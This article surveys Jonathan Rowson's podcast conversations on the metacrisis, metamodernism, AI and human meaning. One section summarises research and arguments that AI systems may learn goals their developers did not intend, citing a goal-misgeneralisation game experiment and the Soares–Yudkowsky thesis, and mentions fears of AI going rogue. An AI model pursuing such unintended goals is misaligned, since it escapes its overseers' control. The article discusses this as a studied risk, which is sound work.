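# Jonathan Rowson's podcast conversations on the metacrisis and AI

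## Who Rowson is, where he has spoken, and what he means by the metacrisis

Jonathan Rowson is a Scottish chess grandmaster and philosopher who argues that humanity's separate crises, from climate change to failing government, share a root in how people perceive and understand the world. He calls that root the metacrisis. Born in 1977, he grew up in Aberdeen and was British chess champion from 2004 to 2006. He says in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 127* that he ranked as high as 139th in the world and stopped competing at about 29. He earned degrees from Oxford, Harvard and Bristol, wrote a doctoral thesis on the concept of wisdom, and spent seven years in public policy research. According to the guest biography in The Great Simplification's *The Flip, the Formation, and the Fun*, he directed the Social Brain Centre at the Royal Society of Arts in London, where he wrote reports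 on climate change and spirituality. In 2016 he and Tomas Björkman founded Perspectiva, a charity that publishes books, runs a festival and studies how "systems, souls, and society" relate.

### The conversations

Rowson has talked about these ideas on a number of podcasts and recorded dialogues. The main ones are:

- February 2021: Anna Katharina Schaffner, a cultural historian at the University of Kent, in Perspectiva's *On Pickles, the Wisdom of Going Meta and the Global We* (2021).
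- March 2021: Terry Patten, a philosopher and entrepreneur, in New Republic of the Heart's *Tasting the Pickle* (2021).
- 2021: Jim Rutt, a former public-company chief executive, on Rowson's book about chess and life (episode 127 of The Jim Rutt Show).
- 2021: Rutt again, this time on the metacrisis, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 041*.
- October 2021: the podcast Artificial Intelligence and You.
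- November 2021: a two-part conversation that begins with Deep Transformation's *Jonathan Rowson (Part 1)*.
- Undated: an interview with the writer Sarah Wilson for the Collapse Series on her podcast, Wild.
- April 2024, published in June: Nate Hagens, who hosts The Great Simplification, a podcast about energy, ecology and the economy.
- September 2025: Do Radio.

None of these dates from 2026, though Rowson has gone on writing about the same themes.

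Both Rutt episodes and the Hagens episode have full but rough transcripts. Rutt's carry a notice that neither the show nor Rowson has revised them. Hagens's was generated by software, and Hagens's institute has not fully proofed it. Some errors are easy to spot, such as "cosmal vision" for the Mesoamerican term "cosmovision" in one of Rutt's transcripts and "Peter Fidler" for the Russian grandmaster Peter Svidler in Hagens's. Quotations may therefore be inexact, and short ones are safer than long ones. Rowson's essays from the same years are a useful check on what he meant. Deep Transformation has time-stamped show notes, which list the topics but not what he said about them. In the two conversations about the metacrisis, AI comes up only in passing.

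### Ten kinds of metacrisis, and "the pickle"

Rowson's best-known statement of the idea is *Tasting the Pickle* (Rowson, 2021), an essay published in February 2021 that sorts the world's troubles into layers. He told The Jim Rutt Show that the essay grew out of his frustration with talk of "the meta crisis", a term he heard constantly among people working on social change, few of whom could define it.

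The outermost layer is the emergency. Climate change demands fast action, and governments have declared as much, yet emissions keep rising. Rowson explains this through a second layer, the political and economic crisis, using "crisis" in its Greek sense of a moment that calls for judgement. Absolute poverty has fallen, and literacy and life expectancy have risen, while ecosystems degrade and inequality damages societies. People cannot agree on what this mixture means, so they cannot agree on how radically to change course. Rowson attributes the difficulty of reaching a judgement to the meta-crises, which are failures in how people learn, know, imagine and think of themselves as a group.

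When Rutt asked for a neat definition, Rowson said he did not really have one, but offered a quick version, a "crisis of perception and understanding" inside all the other crises. He objected to the definite article, though. "I don't really think there is the meta crisis," he told Rutt, and he listed ten kinds partly to show how silly it would be to settle on one. In the essay he groups the ten under four broad patterns and varies the spelling (meta/crisis, metacrisis, meta-crisis, meta crisis) to show which pattern he means.

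| Pattern | Kind | What Rowson thinks is going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-emotional | Cosmopolitics | People talk about what "we" must do, but no global "we" exists that could do it |
| Educational | World system dynamics | Few people see how the economy, technology and psychology fit together |
| Educational | Historiography | Modern and postmodern culture have failed to produce a successor |
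| Educational | Philosophy of education | Societies are failing to learn how to learn, and one generation struggles to teach the next how to live |
| Epistemic | Ideology | Systems undermine themselves, as when too much liberty weakens liberalism |
| Epistemic | Epistemology | Rival descriptions of the world have become part of the world that people are trying to describe |
| Epistemic | Design | Win-lose competition, amplified by technology, pushes civilisation towards collapse |
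| Spiritual | Consciousness | People notice that their thoughts, values and actions do not fit together, and cannot tell why |
| Spiritual | Arts and humanities | Existing society limits the futures that people can picture |
| Spiritual | Cosmovision | People use spirituality to dodge politics, or ignore the spiritual side of life altogether |

Rowson illustrates the entry on epistemology with climate change. Experts and publics disagree about whether the situation is challenging, grim or apocalyptic. Rowson thinks this disagreement is part of the climate problem because it is one of the things that stops people from acting. He doesn't see it as something that better information will clear up before work on the problem can begin.

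Rowson proposed a more everyday name for the whole predicament, "the pickle", which he told Rutt meant "the whole goddamn thing": the emergency, the crisis and all the meta-crises together. He wanted a new name partly because "meta crisis" is a double negative to most listeners, since "crisis" is gloomy and "meta" is obscure. He also takes optimists such as Steven Pinker seriously and accepts much of their evidence, and he thought a word implying that everything is going wrong would sound untrue to people who look outside on a sunny day and find that the world seems good.

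"Tasting" the pickle means telling its ingredients apart without treating them as separate problems. Rowson takes this idea from the philosopher Owen Barfield, who held that we can distinguish thinking from perceiving even though neither happens without the other.

### Metacrisis against polycrisis

Two years later, Rowson was defending the word he had tried to push into the background, after the rival term "polycrisis" had gone mainstream. "Polycrisis" goes back to the French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern. The historian Adam Tooze popularised it, and the Financial Times chose it as the word for 2022. In *Prefixing the World*, a September 2023 essay published by Perspectiva, Rowson wrote that he noticed himself bristling. He freely uses the definite article in the essay, and now defines "the metacrisis" as a historically specific threat to "truth, beauty, and goodness" that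 arises because people persistently misunderstand, misvalue and misappropriate reality. He describes it as a root cause, both singular and plural, and as a "multi-faceted delusion".

The phrase partly reconciles the two positions, since the ten kinds can still be seen as facets of one misreading. But Rowson's view did change. In 2021 he thought looking for a single metacrisis was a mistake, and by 2023 he was asserting a common cause. He uses "delusion" to mean a misreading of how things are, and his examples include pursuing indefinite economic growth on a finite planet and going to war without good reason.

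He gave his plainest spoken account of the argument in 2024, on The Great Simplification. He began by explaining that polycrisis theorists typically mean at least three systems malfunctioning at once, with effects that compound until nobody can trace cause and effect well enough to know where to intervene. His example was the pandemic, when schools and businesses closed for health reasons and everyone felt the effects. Health, education and the economy had become so entangled that there was no obvious place to intervene.

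Rowson accepts that as a description but objects to the habit of mind he thinks "polycrisis" encourages. Leaders can adopt the word, he told Hagens, and still talk about the world as an "it", a machine with several faults that somebody must fix. The word lets people survey the system from outside, but it doesn't help them look within, at the story about human beings and the purpose of life that runs through a society, or beyond, towards a different view of the world. Rowson likes the prefix "meta" because it can mean after, within, between or beyond. In the Perspectiva essay he adds that "beyond" includes getting beyond crisis thinking itself, which he suspects keeps people stuck.

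Rowson did not return to the pandemic to show Hagens what looking within it would involve, but his 2021 essay gives an idea of it. In it, he calls Covid-19 a reckoning. Millions of people lived through facts that had long been true, such as the fragility of supply chains and the worth of care work, and so those facts became real to them. The huge collective effort to prevent untimely deaths also raised the question of what life is for. A systems diagram of schools, hospitals and firms would show none of this. It is less clear whether a health minister could have used these observations.

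Thomas Homer-Dixon, a leading polycrisis theorist, has responded to Rowson. He directs the Cascade Institute, a research centre that has worked to make the concept of polycrisis rigorous enough for policy. In *Mind over matter?*, a published exchange with his colleague Megan Shipman, he calls Rowson's argument important and credible and says he is receptive to its turn towards ideas. But he worries that Rowson seems to think it is "ideas all the way down".

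The objection has force against the 2023 definition, which locates the root cause in a misreading of reality, so one can ask what caused the misreading. Material conditions, such as cheap fossil energy, presumably shape what people believe as well as the reverse. Rowson's practical advice is less vulnerable to the objection. He writes that nobody should set down their political, economic and technological tools, and that political problems arise in a culture with spiritual dimensions, which is a weaker claim than that they have spiritual solutions. Homer-Dixon's openness does count against Rowson on one point. He is a prominent polycrisis theorist and is willing to bring beliefs into the analysis, so the word "polycrisis" does not stop people from looking within, even if much of the work under that label has so far neglected to.

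Rowson also claims that the choice of prefix affects whether people feel able to act. He argues that "poly" leaves them as spectators awaiting instructions, while "meta" makes them participants. *The problem with ‘polycrisis’* (2023), a newsletter post, reports that Rowson had persuaded its author that the two words have different effects on our sense of agency. Researchers could test this psychological claim by experiment. Rowson supports it with political slogans such as "Take Back Control", which suggest that repeated phrases can move people. But that slogan is a plain instruction in everyday English, and Rowson admitted in 2021 that "metacrisis" is neither plain nor inviting.

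### Metamodernism

Rowson often presents the metacrisis alongside metamodernism, a loose movement in philosophy and cultural criticism. As he explained to Hagens, modernism is the faith in science, reason and progress that has shaped the last four to six centuries. Postmodernists criticise that faith by asking who has benefited from progress and who was exploited to achieve it, and they point to colonialism, slavery and fossil fuels. Metamodernists try to reconcile the two views. They keep the modern commitment to progress (Rowson is grateful for anaesthetic at the dentist) and to values such as truth and love, but accept that nobody can hold those commitments innocently any more.

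He illustrates this with a joke from the Italian novelist Umberto Eco. A man cannot tell a sophisticated woman "I love you madly", because both of them know the line from Barbara Cartland's romances. The postmodern solution is to say, "As Barbara Cartland would put it, I love you madly." Rowson's metamodern lover knows that they both understand the irony, but says "I love you" anyway and means it.

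Rowson thinks the stages overlap rather than form a ladder, since people can hold premodern religious beliefs and carry smartphones. He also separates several strands, including one that studies films and novels and a political one associated with the pseudonymous writer Hanzi Freinacht, whose supporters want mass education to help whole populations grow into the complexity of the times. Rowson sees the sense in this but warns that it can sound "crypto fascist", as though the state would force people to develop. His own version is more a temperament than a programme, and combines a suspicion that modernity is ending with some reluctance to let it go. The stages bear on the third of his ten kinds of metacrisis. If people in a modern culture cannot see the harm it does, and people in a postmodern one cannot propose anything, then a society stuck between the two will struggle to respond to its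 problems, however well its members understand them.

### The metacrisis as a coordination problem

Other writers use the same word for something less inward. The most influential is Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founder of the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public reasoning. In Rowson's summary, Schmachtenberger looks for the "generator functions" of catastrophe, the basic patterns that keep producing new dangers. Companies and states compete in win-lose games. Each can gain in the short term by damaging something they all share, such as the atmosphere, and each fears falling behind if it holds back. Technology multiplies the damage this competition can do. In *What is Worldmaking?*, Rowson (2026) summarizes the thesis from memory: "Rivalrous dynamics, multiplied by exponential technology, self-terminates."

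On this account, nobody needs to be deluded. Two fishing fleets may both know that the stock is collapsing and still keep fishing, because whichever stops first leaves its catch to the other. The remedy is to change the rules. In 2021 Rutt made a related point, citing the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake regularly outmanoeuvre large groups whose members each have only a little to lose. Rowson agreed, but said on The Jim Rutt Show that Rutt had described "the crisis as such". Rowson's view differs from the coordination view because he thinks the meta-crises explain why people fail to solve that crisis. New rules need political will on an unprecedented scale, and whether people can summon it depends on how they see themselves and one another, and on what they think life is for.

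Schmachtenberger and Rowson disagree about which problem comes first. If Schmachtenberger is right, even clear-sighted people would stay trapped until somebody redesigned the incentives. Rowson in effect replies that incentives depend on what people want, and that analysts go wrong when they treat people as fixed. The fishing fleets face their dilemma only as long as each cares mainly about its own catch. That is true, but the change in outlook would have to reach nearly every fleet before any of them could safely limit its catch.

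The two positions overlap more than this contrast implies. Rowson includes the generator function among his ten kinds, under "design", and Schmachtenberger believes that people with godlike technology will need the wisdom of bodhisattvas, the enlightened helpers of Buddhist tradition. In 2023 Rowson wrote only that Schmachtenberger uses the word "slightly differently".

He is more sceptical of a prediction tied to the coordination view, Schmachtenberger's "hard fork hypothesis". It holds that a world in which some things go very well and others very badly is unstable, and so will either mature into a better-coordinated civilisation or slide into cascading disasters. Rowson shares the sense of instability, but he cannot decide whether the hypothesis is an axiom, a useful rule of thumb or "an article of faith". He points to a third possible outcome, a simpler, more resilient world, and doubts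 that anyone has the data to say whether a fork is near.

He also asked Rutt whether it makes sense to speak of the planet as one system, given how differently China, India and the West organise life. Rutt answered that the pursuit of return on money drives all of them. Rowson did not fundamentally disagree, but he saw a risk of economic determinism. His question was fair, and it also applies to his own later definition, because if societies differ too much to form one system, it is not obvious that they share one delusion.

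### Whether the word is too vague

Rutt, who sometimes uses the word himself, told Rowson in their first conversation that he finds "meta" to be "a little bit of a bullshit indicator". Rowson partly agreed, replying that going meta is easy to do badly. For example, someone who announces that a debate is going nowhere usually ends the debate without engaging with it. But he said that going meta is a skill when done well, and sometimes the only way to get a wider view of a question. He also said people should stop getting excited about it, because it is ordinary. A speech about how to give speeches is meta, and so is moving from talking about apples and pears to talking about fruit. In the second conversation he said that the term "should have a health warning on it".

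His best example of going meta is the argument over Brexit. For months, British politicians and commentators called one proposal after another democratic or undemocratic. Rowson says hardly anyone asked what democracy meant in that context, and whether it was only a matter of majorities or also of institutions and history. Going meta would have meant asking that question, which might have shown the two sides that they meant different things by the word.

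This defends the prefix well but does less to justify the noun. The term can be stretched to fit almost any bad news, because it can mean a crisis within, between, after or beyond other crises, it comes in ten kinds, and Rowson warns that his latest definition "might change". Later users have tried to define it more precisely. *From Polycrisis to Metacrisis*, a white paper from the organisation Life Itself, compares polycrisis to a set of symptoms and metacrisis to the illness that produces them.

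The medical comparison highlights the part of Rowson's 2023 position that could turn out to be wrong, his claim that the world's problems have a common cause people could do something about. By his account, polycrisis theorists think the problems have no discernible common cause. A doctor who suspects that one illness is causing several symptoms can order a test, but Rowson did not propose a test of his claim to either Rutt or Hagens.

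## What he said about AI and technology

Rowson talks about AI for only a few minutes in his long conversations with Rutt and Hagens, usually while making another point. He speaks from unusual experience, because computers overtook human players during his chess career. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, when Rowson was a 20-year-old student. By the time he gave up competitive chess about nine years later, the best programs could beat anyone.

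### AlphaZero and who owns it

AI first came up in Rowson's conversations with Rutt in 2021, when they discussed *The Moves That Matter*, Rowson's 2019 book about chess and life. Rutt had picked out a passage on how a player knows when it is time to decide. Rowson explained that a strong player soon narrows the choice to two or three moves and then mostly waits for one to feel right, much as a designer tries a painting in different places until it looks good. He said the player does some calculation but relies mostly on a kind of perception that comes from years of experience. Rutt contrasted this with Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov by calculating faster, and wondered whether newer programs had something like intuition.

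On The Jim Rutt Show, Rowson said people used to claim that a computer would never have intuition. He credited Kasparov with seeing that a machine that calculates enough ends up with "a kind of synthetic intuition". That description fits Deep Blue's descendants better than Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which Rowson went on to discuss. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, the conventional engine it beat, and compensated with a neural network that had learned which positions and moves looked promising. This is closer to Rowson's own description of how a grandmaster chooses a move, although AlphaZero has no body to give it the visceral "yes" that he thinks settles the choice for a human player.

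People often asked Rowson how he felt about AlphaZero's games. As a player, he was "mesmerized" by how the program gave up pieces for an advantage that came much later, and by what he called its creative flair in attacking the opposing king. But he "wasn't that excited" as a philosopher and social theorist, because the games seemed to him like more of something people already knew was possible. He thought how well a machine plays chess or Go was just "a matter of time and a matter of bytes and bits". He said the fundamental question was "who owns this technology and what do they want for the world", and asked how to bring it under safe control "before it gets out of hand". Rutt called this one of the many dimensions of the metacrisis and moved on.

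Rowson was probably right that a stronger chess player changes little outside chess. But AlphaZero was important to researchers because the same learning method, given different rules, also mastered Go and the Japanese game shogi, and he passed over this. His question about ownership is far more pressing for a general method of acquiring skill than for a chess program, because the method's owner does not have to decide in advance what to use it for.

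### "The intellect needs company"

In their second conversation, Rutt was bleak about human intelligence. He said people can hold about seven things in mind at once and evolved to live in small bands, so a world of billions of connected strangers is too much for them. He thought they were much better at perceiving and at living in a body. Rowson said he had nothing against the intellect, having played chess for a living, but that the world had outpaced it and left it "outgunned".

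Rowson said that expertise within a precise area still matters, but computers can increasingly supply it. Any phone can run a chess engine stronger than a strong grandmaster, he said, and AI could already do some eye examinations better than the best doctors. He thought it was still difficult to see how everything connects, what it means and "what it's for". He concluded on The Jim Rutt Show that people also need other forms of understanding, including a sense of beauty: "The intellect needs company." Rutt added that nobody can keep an advanced civilisation going without a lot of logic-chopping and reductionist science, and Rowson agreed.

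He supported the point with the work of the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist, whose book *The Matter With Things* was published by Perspectiva later that year. McGilchrist argues that animals need two kinds of attention at once. A bird has to focus narrowly to pick a seed out of the grit while staying broadly alert for predators. McGilchrist associates narrow attention with the left hemisphere of the brain and broad attention with the right, and thinks each brings its own way of seeing the world. Narrow attention breaks things into parts that people can manipulate, while broad attention takes in context and the uniqueness of particular things.

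Rowson applied this to culture. He told Rutt that the urge to break things up, "turn them into algorithms" and put them into code is useful but has gone beyond its proper role. He called this way of thinking a "fundamentally inferior form of intelligence" compared with grasping the context as a whole. McGilchrist describes the right hemisphere as the master and the left as its emissary. Three years after talking to Rutt, Rowson gave Hagens an example of how the two should work together. Someone developing a sociological theory of time may need a physicist to check a detail, but they need a view of the whole to know which detail to ask about.

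Rowson told Rutt that he thought the neuroscience was sound, but brain imaging raises one objection. Jared Nielsen and colleagues at the University of Utah (2013) compared scans of 1,011 people aged 7 to 29, looking for individuals whose left or right hemisphere had the stronger network overall. They found that particular functions lean to one side, but no evidence of people with a generally dominant hemisphere. This doesn't refute McGilchrist, because he doesn't sort people into left-brained and right-brained types. But Rowson uses McGilchrist's idea that one hemisphere can dominate an entire culture, and the finding makes it harder to say what that would mean.

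His argument could hold without the anatomy, since narrow and broad attention are different activities wherever in the brain they happen. A bigger difficulty is that AI no longer fits neatly on the narrow side. Programmers wrote explicit rules for judging positions into Deep Blue, but AlphaZero learned its own judgements, and today's language models learn their sensitivity to context from examples. Although they run on code, they don't necessarily work by breaking a situation down into rules. The Jim Rutt Show later had McGilchrist on for two episodes about *The Matter With Things*.

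Rowson also discusses attention when he talks about more ordinary technology. In his 2021 list of features of a better society, he asked for a world in which people are "not beholden to addictive gadgets and platforms", are properly paid for the use of their data, and "want what we want to want". The last phrase alludes to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's point that people have desires about their desires. Someone scrolling at midnight, for example, may want to keep scrolling and also wish they didn't want to. Rowson told Hagens that smartphones let people carry the world's problems in their pockets, and that habit and algorithms keep them checking. They then see others apparently doing important work and feel that they are doing nothing. He said he was not immune to any of this.

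### AI among the dangers

When Hagens asked in 2024 how he personally experienced the metacrisis, Rowson answered "with quite a lot of dissonance". He lives in a fairly affluent part of London, in a more or less stable country, and has a good deal to lose, yet he thinks a vast delusion is playing out and getting worse. The first danger he listed, which he thought quite likely, was a "socio economic heart attack", a phrase he had picked up from one of Hagens's earlier guests. The second was a third world war, which he called "not unlikely" as countries fight over resources and authoritarian leaders try to justify themselves through conquest, and the third was AI.

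On The Great Simplification, Rowson mentioned "all the more subtle problems of AI" and said that what exactly they are would be "a whole conversation". He named one, a big shift in people's capacity to make sense of things on the internet, and said misinformation was likely to get worse. This problem may be serious even though it is subtle. If the metacrisis is a failure of perception and understanding, a technology that makes it harder to tell what is true damages the ability he thinks people need to deal with war and economic collapse. He didn't make that connection himself before moving on to spirituality.

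Rowson brought AI up again when Hagens asked how he keeps his balance amid so much bad news. He said part of the problem is going online and finding people who think that civilisation is doing wonderfully and that AI will solve the energy problem and make everyone "fabulously wealthy". He finds this "wearisome because it doesn't ring true", and thinks it distracts attention from what needs to be done. He is more generous to optimists like Steven Pinker, and with reason, since Pinker's evidence concerns progress that has already happened, while the AI enthusiasts are making a forecast. Some of their predictions about what AI would be able to do have come true. Whether the gains will reach everyone depends on who controls them, which relates to what Rowson said about AlphaZero.

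Rowson also uses AI to start conversations. When Hagens said that he had largely failed to interest people near his home in these subjects, Rowson suggested asking a hairdresser or a local shopkeeper how they feel about AI. He admitted that they won't always be ready for the question, but said they may get curious after a few weeks of small talk.

His writing since then gives AI a similar share of attention, at least until recently. Between mid-April and early July 2025, Rowson published a dozen posts in his newsletter, *The Joyous Struggle*, on subjects including modernity, rain and a coffee machine, and none has AI in its title. The tone had changed by October 2026, when he returned from a forum in Berlin and wrote that recent stories about the existential risks of AI had added to a sense of "the future being foreclosed without democratic consent". He also quoted an equation by one of the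 speakers, Erik Fernholm: "Moloch+AI = Death." Moloch is a nickname for the competitive traps that Schmachtenberger describes, and Rowson thought the equation was equivalent to Schmachtenberger's thesis. In the equation, AI makes an existing danger deadly, whereas it had been a separate item in the list Rowson gave Hagens.

### Conscious machines

Rowson commented on machine consciousness only once in these conversations, after Hagens said that society needs a kind of discussion that "cuts through the AI and the bollocks online". Rowson answered by quoting his colleague Ivo Mensch, a former Zen monk who does theoretical work for Perspectiva and thinks the challenge in an age of AI is "to make consciousness relevant". Rowson said he wasn't sure about artificial general intelligence, or whether anything like conscious AI would ever exist. "I doubt it, personally, but I could be wrong," he said.

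He gave no reason for the doubt, but the neuroscientist Anil Seth offers one in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*. People who expect AI to become conscious generally assume that the right computation is enough. Seth argues instead that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, in which case greater intelligence would not bring a machine any closer to it. He also thinks certain human biases make conscious AI seem more plausible than it is. Functionalists disagree. They think consciousness depends on how a system is organised, so a silicon system with the right organisation would be conscious too. No agreed test can decide between the two views, so Rowson's "I could be wrong" seems about right. Later in the conversation he told Hagens that he believes consciousness is a fundamental feature of reality, but that doesn't settle whether a computer could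 have it.

Mensch's line makes most sense if the doubt is justified. If machines came to do most skilled work without being aware of anything, awareness would no longer be part of what makes a person useful to an employer, and people would have to find another use for it. Rowson asked, "what do we do with that?", and suggested that the answer lies in becoming different kinds of people through long practice. He said that humans have consciousness together with language, but was careful not to say that only humans are conscious. "Relevant" is still a strange word, because consciousness is already relevant to anyone who is in pain or in love. AI threatens its economic value, and it isn't clear that contemplative practice would do much to restore that.

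### The owners' aims and the systems' own

Rowson asked who owns AlphaZero and what they want, which assumes that a system will more or less do what its owners want. His follow-up about safe control allows for something worse, but he didn't say whether he was worried about irresponsible owners or about machines that nobody controls.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, argued on Hagens's podcast in December 2025 for the second worry, that AI systems may pursue objectives nobody intended. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky explain the reasoning in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing in its goals, and many different inner drives could produce the same good scores. Developers can't yet inspect a system to see which drives it has.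 The difference may show only later, when the system is in a situation unlike its training or is powerful enough to pursue its own goals. Soares and Yudkowsky compare this to evolution, which shaped humans to seek out energy-rich foods, though humans went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners. If this is right, a well-meaning owner of an AI is in nearly as much danger as a malicious one.

A simple video game illustrates an early step of the argument. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end of the level, so getting the coin and running to the end earned the same score. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

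Its training scores had not shown the difference. That supports Soares's premise that training for good scores can instil a different aim from the intended one, but it doesn't establish his conclusion. The program was tiny, its mistake was harmless, and the error became much less common when the researchers varied the coin's position in some of the training levels. Developers can only do that, though, if they have already guessed which wrong aim the system might learn.

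Demis Hassabis, who created AlphaZero and heads AI research at Google, is worried about AI too. In a video featured in ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026), he explains why he fears it going rogue. Rowson's question about ownership is unusually easy to answer for AlphaZero, because Google owns it. But Hassabis, who is best placed to say what Google wants, does not assume that the machines will always act as Google intends.

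Ownership still matters a great deal because the owners decide how hard to train a system, how much safety work to do first and whether to release the result. Competition with one another may push them to decide badly, which is the point of Fernholm's equation. This adds to Rowson's question the further question of whether an owner with good aims could slow down despite this competition.

Hagens had been interested in AI for some time. According to the summary in organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023), he and Schmachtenberger discussed it in May 2023 as a "surprisingly overlooked risk" and asked whether it speeds up the metacrisis as a whole. In his conversation with Rowson a year later, he mentioned AI only once, as part of the noise online. With Soares, he moved on to a different problem, the goals of the AI systems themselves.

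### Whether synthesis is still a human speciality

In 2021 Rowson distinguished precise expertise, which computers were taking over, from the work of seeing how things connect. He developed the second idea with Hagens, describing Perspectiva as a community of "expert generalists". Universities, he said, suffer from a "top of the class syndrome". Clever children like being the best, so at each stage they pick the subject where they can stay the best, and they end up knowing a great deal about very little. An expert generalist knows at least one field well enough to recognise competence in others. Rowson thinks unstable times call for such people because somebody has to work out which kinds of knowledge a problem needs.

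Medicine offers a good test, since Rowson had used eye examinations as his example of narrow skill. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated versions of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both started with only some of the facts and had to ask questions, choose tests and combine the results into a diagnosis. At its best the AI was right 85.5% of the time, and the physicians about 20%. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the physicians couldn't use the reference materials they would normally consult. The patients were also simulated, and a real one may be frightened or leave out something important. Still, the AI did better than the generalists at deciding what to ask next and combining scattered clues, which is much closer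 to what Rowson meant by synthesis than reading an eye scan is.

The same has happened in mathematics. In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. The contest avoids problems that a standard method can solve, so contestants have to see which ideas belong together before calculation can help.

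If Rowson's line is meant to separate what people can do from what machines can do, it has moved a long way since 2021. It may still hold for the connections he cares about most, such as those between an economy and the inner lives of the people in it, where answers can't be checked against a correct diagnosis or a finished proof. But that also makes human generalists hard to assess, so it is difficult to show that they make these connections better than machines do.

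He was also making a claim about purpose, which these results don't test. People set the olympiad problems, and in Microsoft's cases the aim was already set as a correct diagnosis. Nobody had to ask whether a frail patient of 90 would want the resulting treatment. A machine could advise on that question, perhaps very well, but the patient would still have to decide what the remaining time is for. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived*, accepts the achievement announced in his title but still complains of "a lack of wisdom and serious reflection" behind the development of AI. Rowson could accept all the machines' successes and make the same complaint.

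## What he said about human meaning

On The Great Simplification in 2024, Hagens asked Rowson whether he was absolutely certain of anything. Rowson said that he wasn't by nature a certain person, which he put down to chess, but that he was completely sure that any future worth having depends on "a fundamental shift in our relationship to reality". He thinks enough people to shape the culture, though not all eight billion, would have to take up questions such as what human beings are living for, what consciousness is for and what goodness is. Otherwise, he thinks collapse or an "authoritarian dystopia" is likely.

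Rowson told Hagens that humanity can't "survive and thrive" without a change in worldview. Ten months earlier, in *Perspectiva in 10 Premises*, he had made the much weaker claim that renewing civilisation "may depend on a new metaphysics", and he called his premises provocations rather than axioms. Few people would dispute the weaker claim. In Homer-Dixon and Shipman's exchange about Rowson's work, Shipman readily agreed that some worldviews have to change.

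He offered no test of this, and it is hard to devise one. If humanity came through the century in good shape, he could say that its relationship to reality must have shifted, unless he had specified beforehand what counts as a shift. At least one precedent also counts against him. In 1987 governments agreed through ordinary diplomacy to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a new view of what life is for. Rowson could fairly answer that this was a single problem for which industry could find substitutes, while today's problems are entangled. But whether diplomacy and engineering can also solve entangled problems is an empirical question, and nobody can be 100 per cent sure of the answer.

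Rowson sums up Perspectiva's contribution as "the flip, the formation, and the fun". The flip is coming to see reality differently, the formation is an education that helps people live accordingly, and the fun is finding working examples of a society they would rather join than the present one.

### The flip

Rowson took the first term from *The Flip*, a book by Jeffrey Kripal, a professor of philosophy and religious thought at Rice University. Kripal told the Essentia Foundation that most academics learn to assume that the world is fundamentally material and that mind is a temporary by-product. Some then have an extraordinary experience and "flip", concluding that consciousness might be fundamental. They still believe in matter, but no longer think it came first.

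Rowson told Hagens that there has to be "a flip of some kind", and he offered a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, people recognise consciousness as a basic feature of reality, which changes how they see virtually everything else. The weak version, for anyone who can't go that far, is a new attitude or a new culture.

The strong version is true only if physicalism is false. Physicalists think consciousness arises from matter arranged in the right way, roughly as wetness arises from water molecules. Their opponents reply that even a complete description of a brain in pain wouldn't explain why the pain feels like anything. This is a good reason to take Kripal's conclusion seriously, but this gap in explanation may lie in human understanding rather than in nature. The alternatives also leave gaps. People who think every particle has a trace of experience have to explain how billions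 of traces add up to one person's headache, and those who think the universe as a whole is conscious have to explain how it comes to contain separate people.

Kripal also relies on stranger evidence. According to a Times Higher Education review of his book *The Flip*, he argued in a 2014 essay that researchers should look to telepathy, near-death experiences and memories of past lives. The biologist Jerry Coyne dismissed this as "woo woo". A reader can accept the puzzle about pain and still reject all these reports, and Rowson did not appeal to them in his conversations with Hagens and Rutt.

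It is unclear how a flip would spread. A sympathetic review, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *who you really are and why it matters* (2021), is by someone who gave up materialism after a personal experience. The reviewer observes that such experiences often convert philosophers and scientists, while "mere reflection rarely does". If so, lectures and essays won't produce many flips. Rowson may partly agree, since he told Hagens that this kind of change needs practice and doesn't happen "in the way that policy happens". But an experience that convinces one person gives others little reason to share the belief.

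Even if the flip is correct, it leaves the practical questions open. Becoming convinced that electrons have some slight experience doesn't help someone decide whether to fly less often. Most of Rowson's recommendations don't depend on the flip, because his case for education, concentration and finding one's calling rests on what makes a human life go well, and a physicalist can accept all of that. A physicalist would find it harder to share Rowson's hope that the human search for purpose might correspond to something in the universe itself.

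### God and the crisis of meaning

He discussed that hope with Rutt in *Jonathan Rowson on The Moves That Matter*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show. Rowson has no religious background, but he said that he doesn't "feel like an atheist" and thinks the existence of God is a possibility worth starting from. Rutt described himself as an agnostic who leans strongly towards atheism. Rutt thought it "grossly hubristic" for people to announce why the universe exists when they have had formal logic for only about 2,500 years and have known about other galaxies for only about a century.

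Rowson granted that the size of the universe makes human questions look slightly absurd, but he didn't think the matter was entirely rational. When he began his research on spirituality at the Royal Society of Arts, he assumed that religion was dying out, but then he noticed that many of the people he met who seemed to be living the fullest lives were religious. He recommended Francis Spufford's book *Unapologetic*, which explains Christianity through what it feels like to be a believer, and said that to be human is to feel a "cosmological longing for something like home". He didn't say that this longing shows such a home exists, and he admitted that he couldn't make much more sense of it than that.

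Rutt and Rowson returned to the subject in The Jim Rutt Show's *Jonathan Rowson on Our Metacrisis Pickle*. Rutt said that metaphysical systems are speculation without evidence, so people should leave one another free to choose among them. Rowson agreed about this freedom but said that metaphysics is "there whether you like it or not", because everyone has some unspoken view of how the world works, and it affects what they think is possible.

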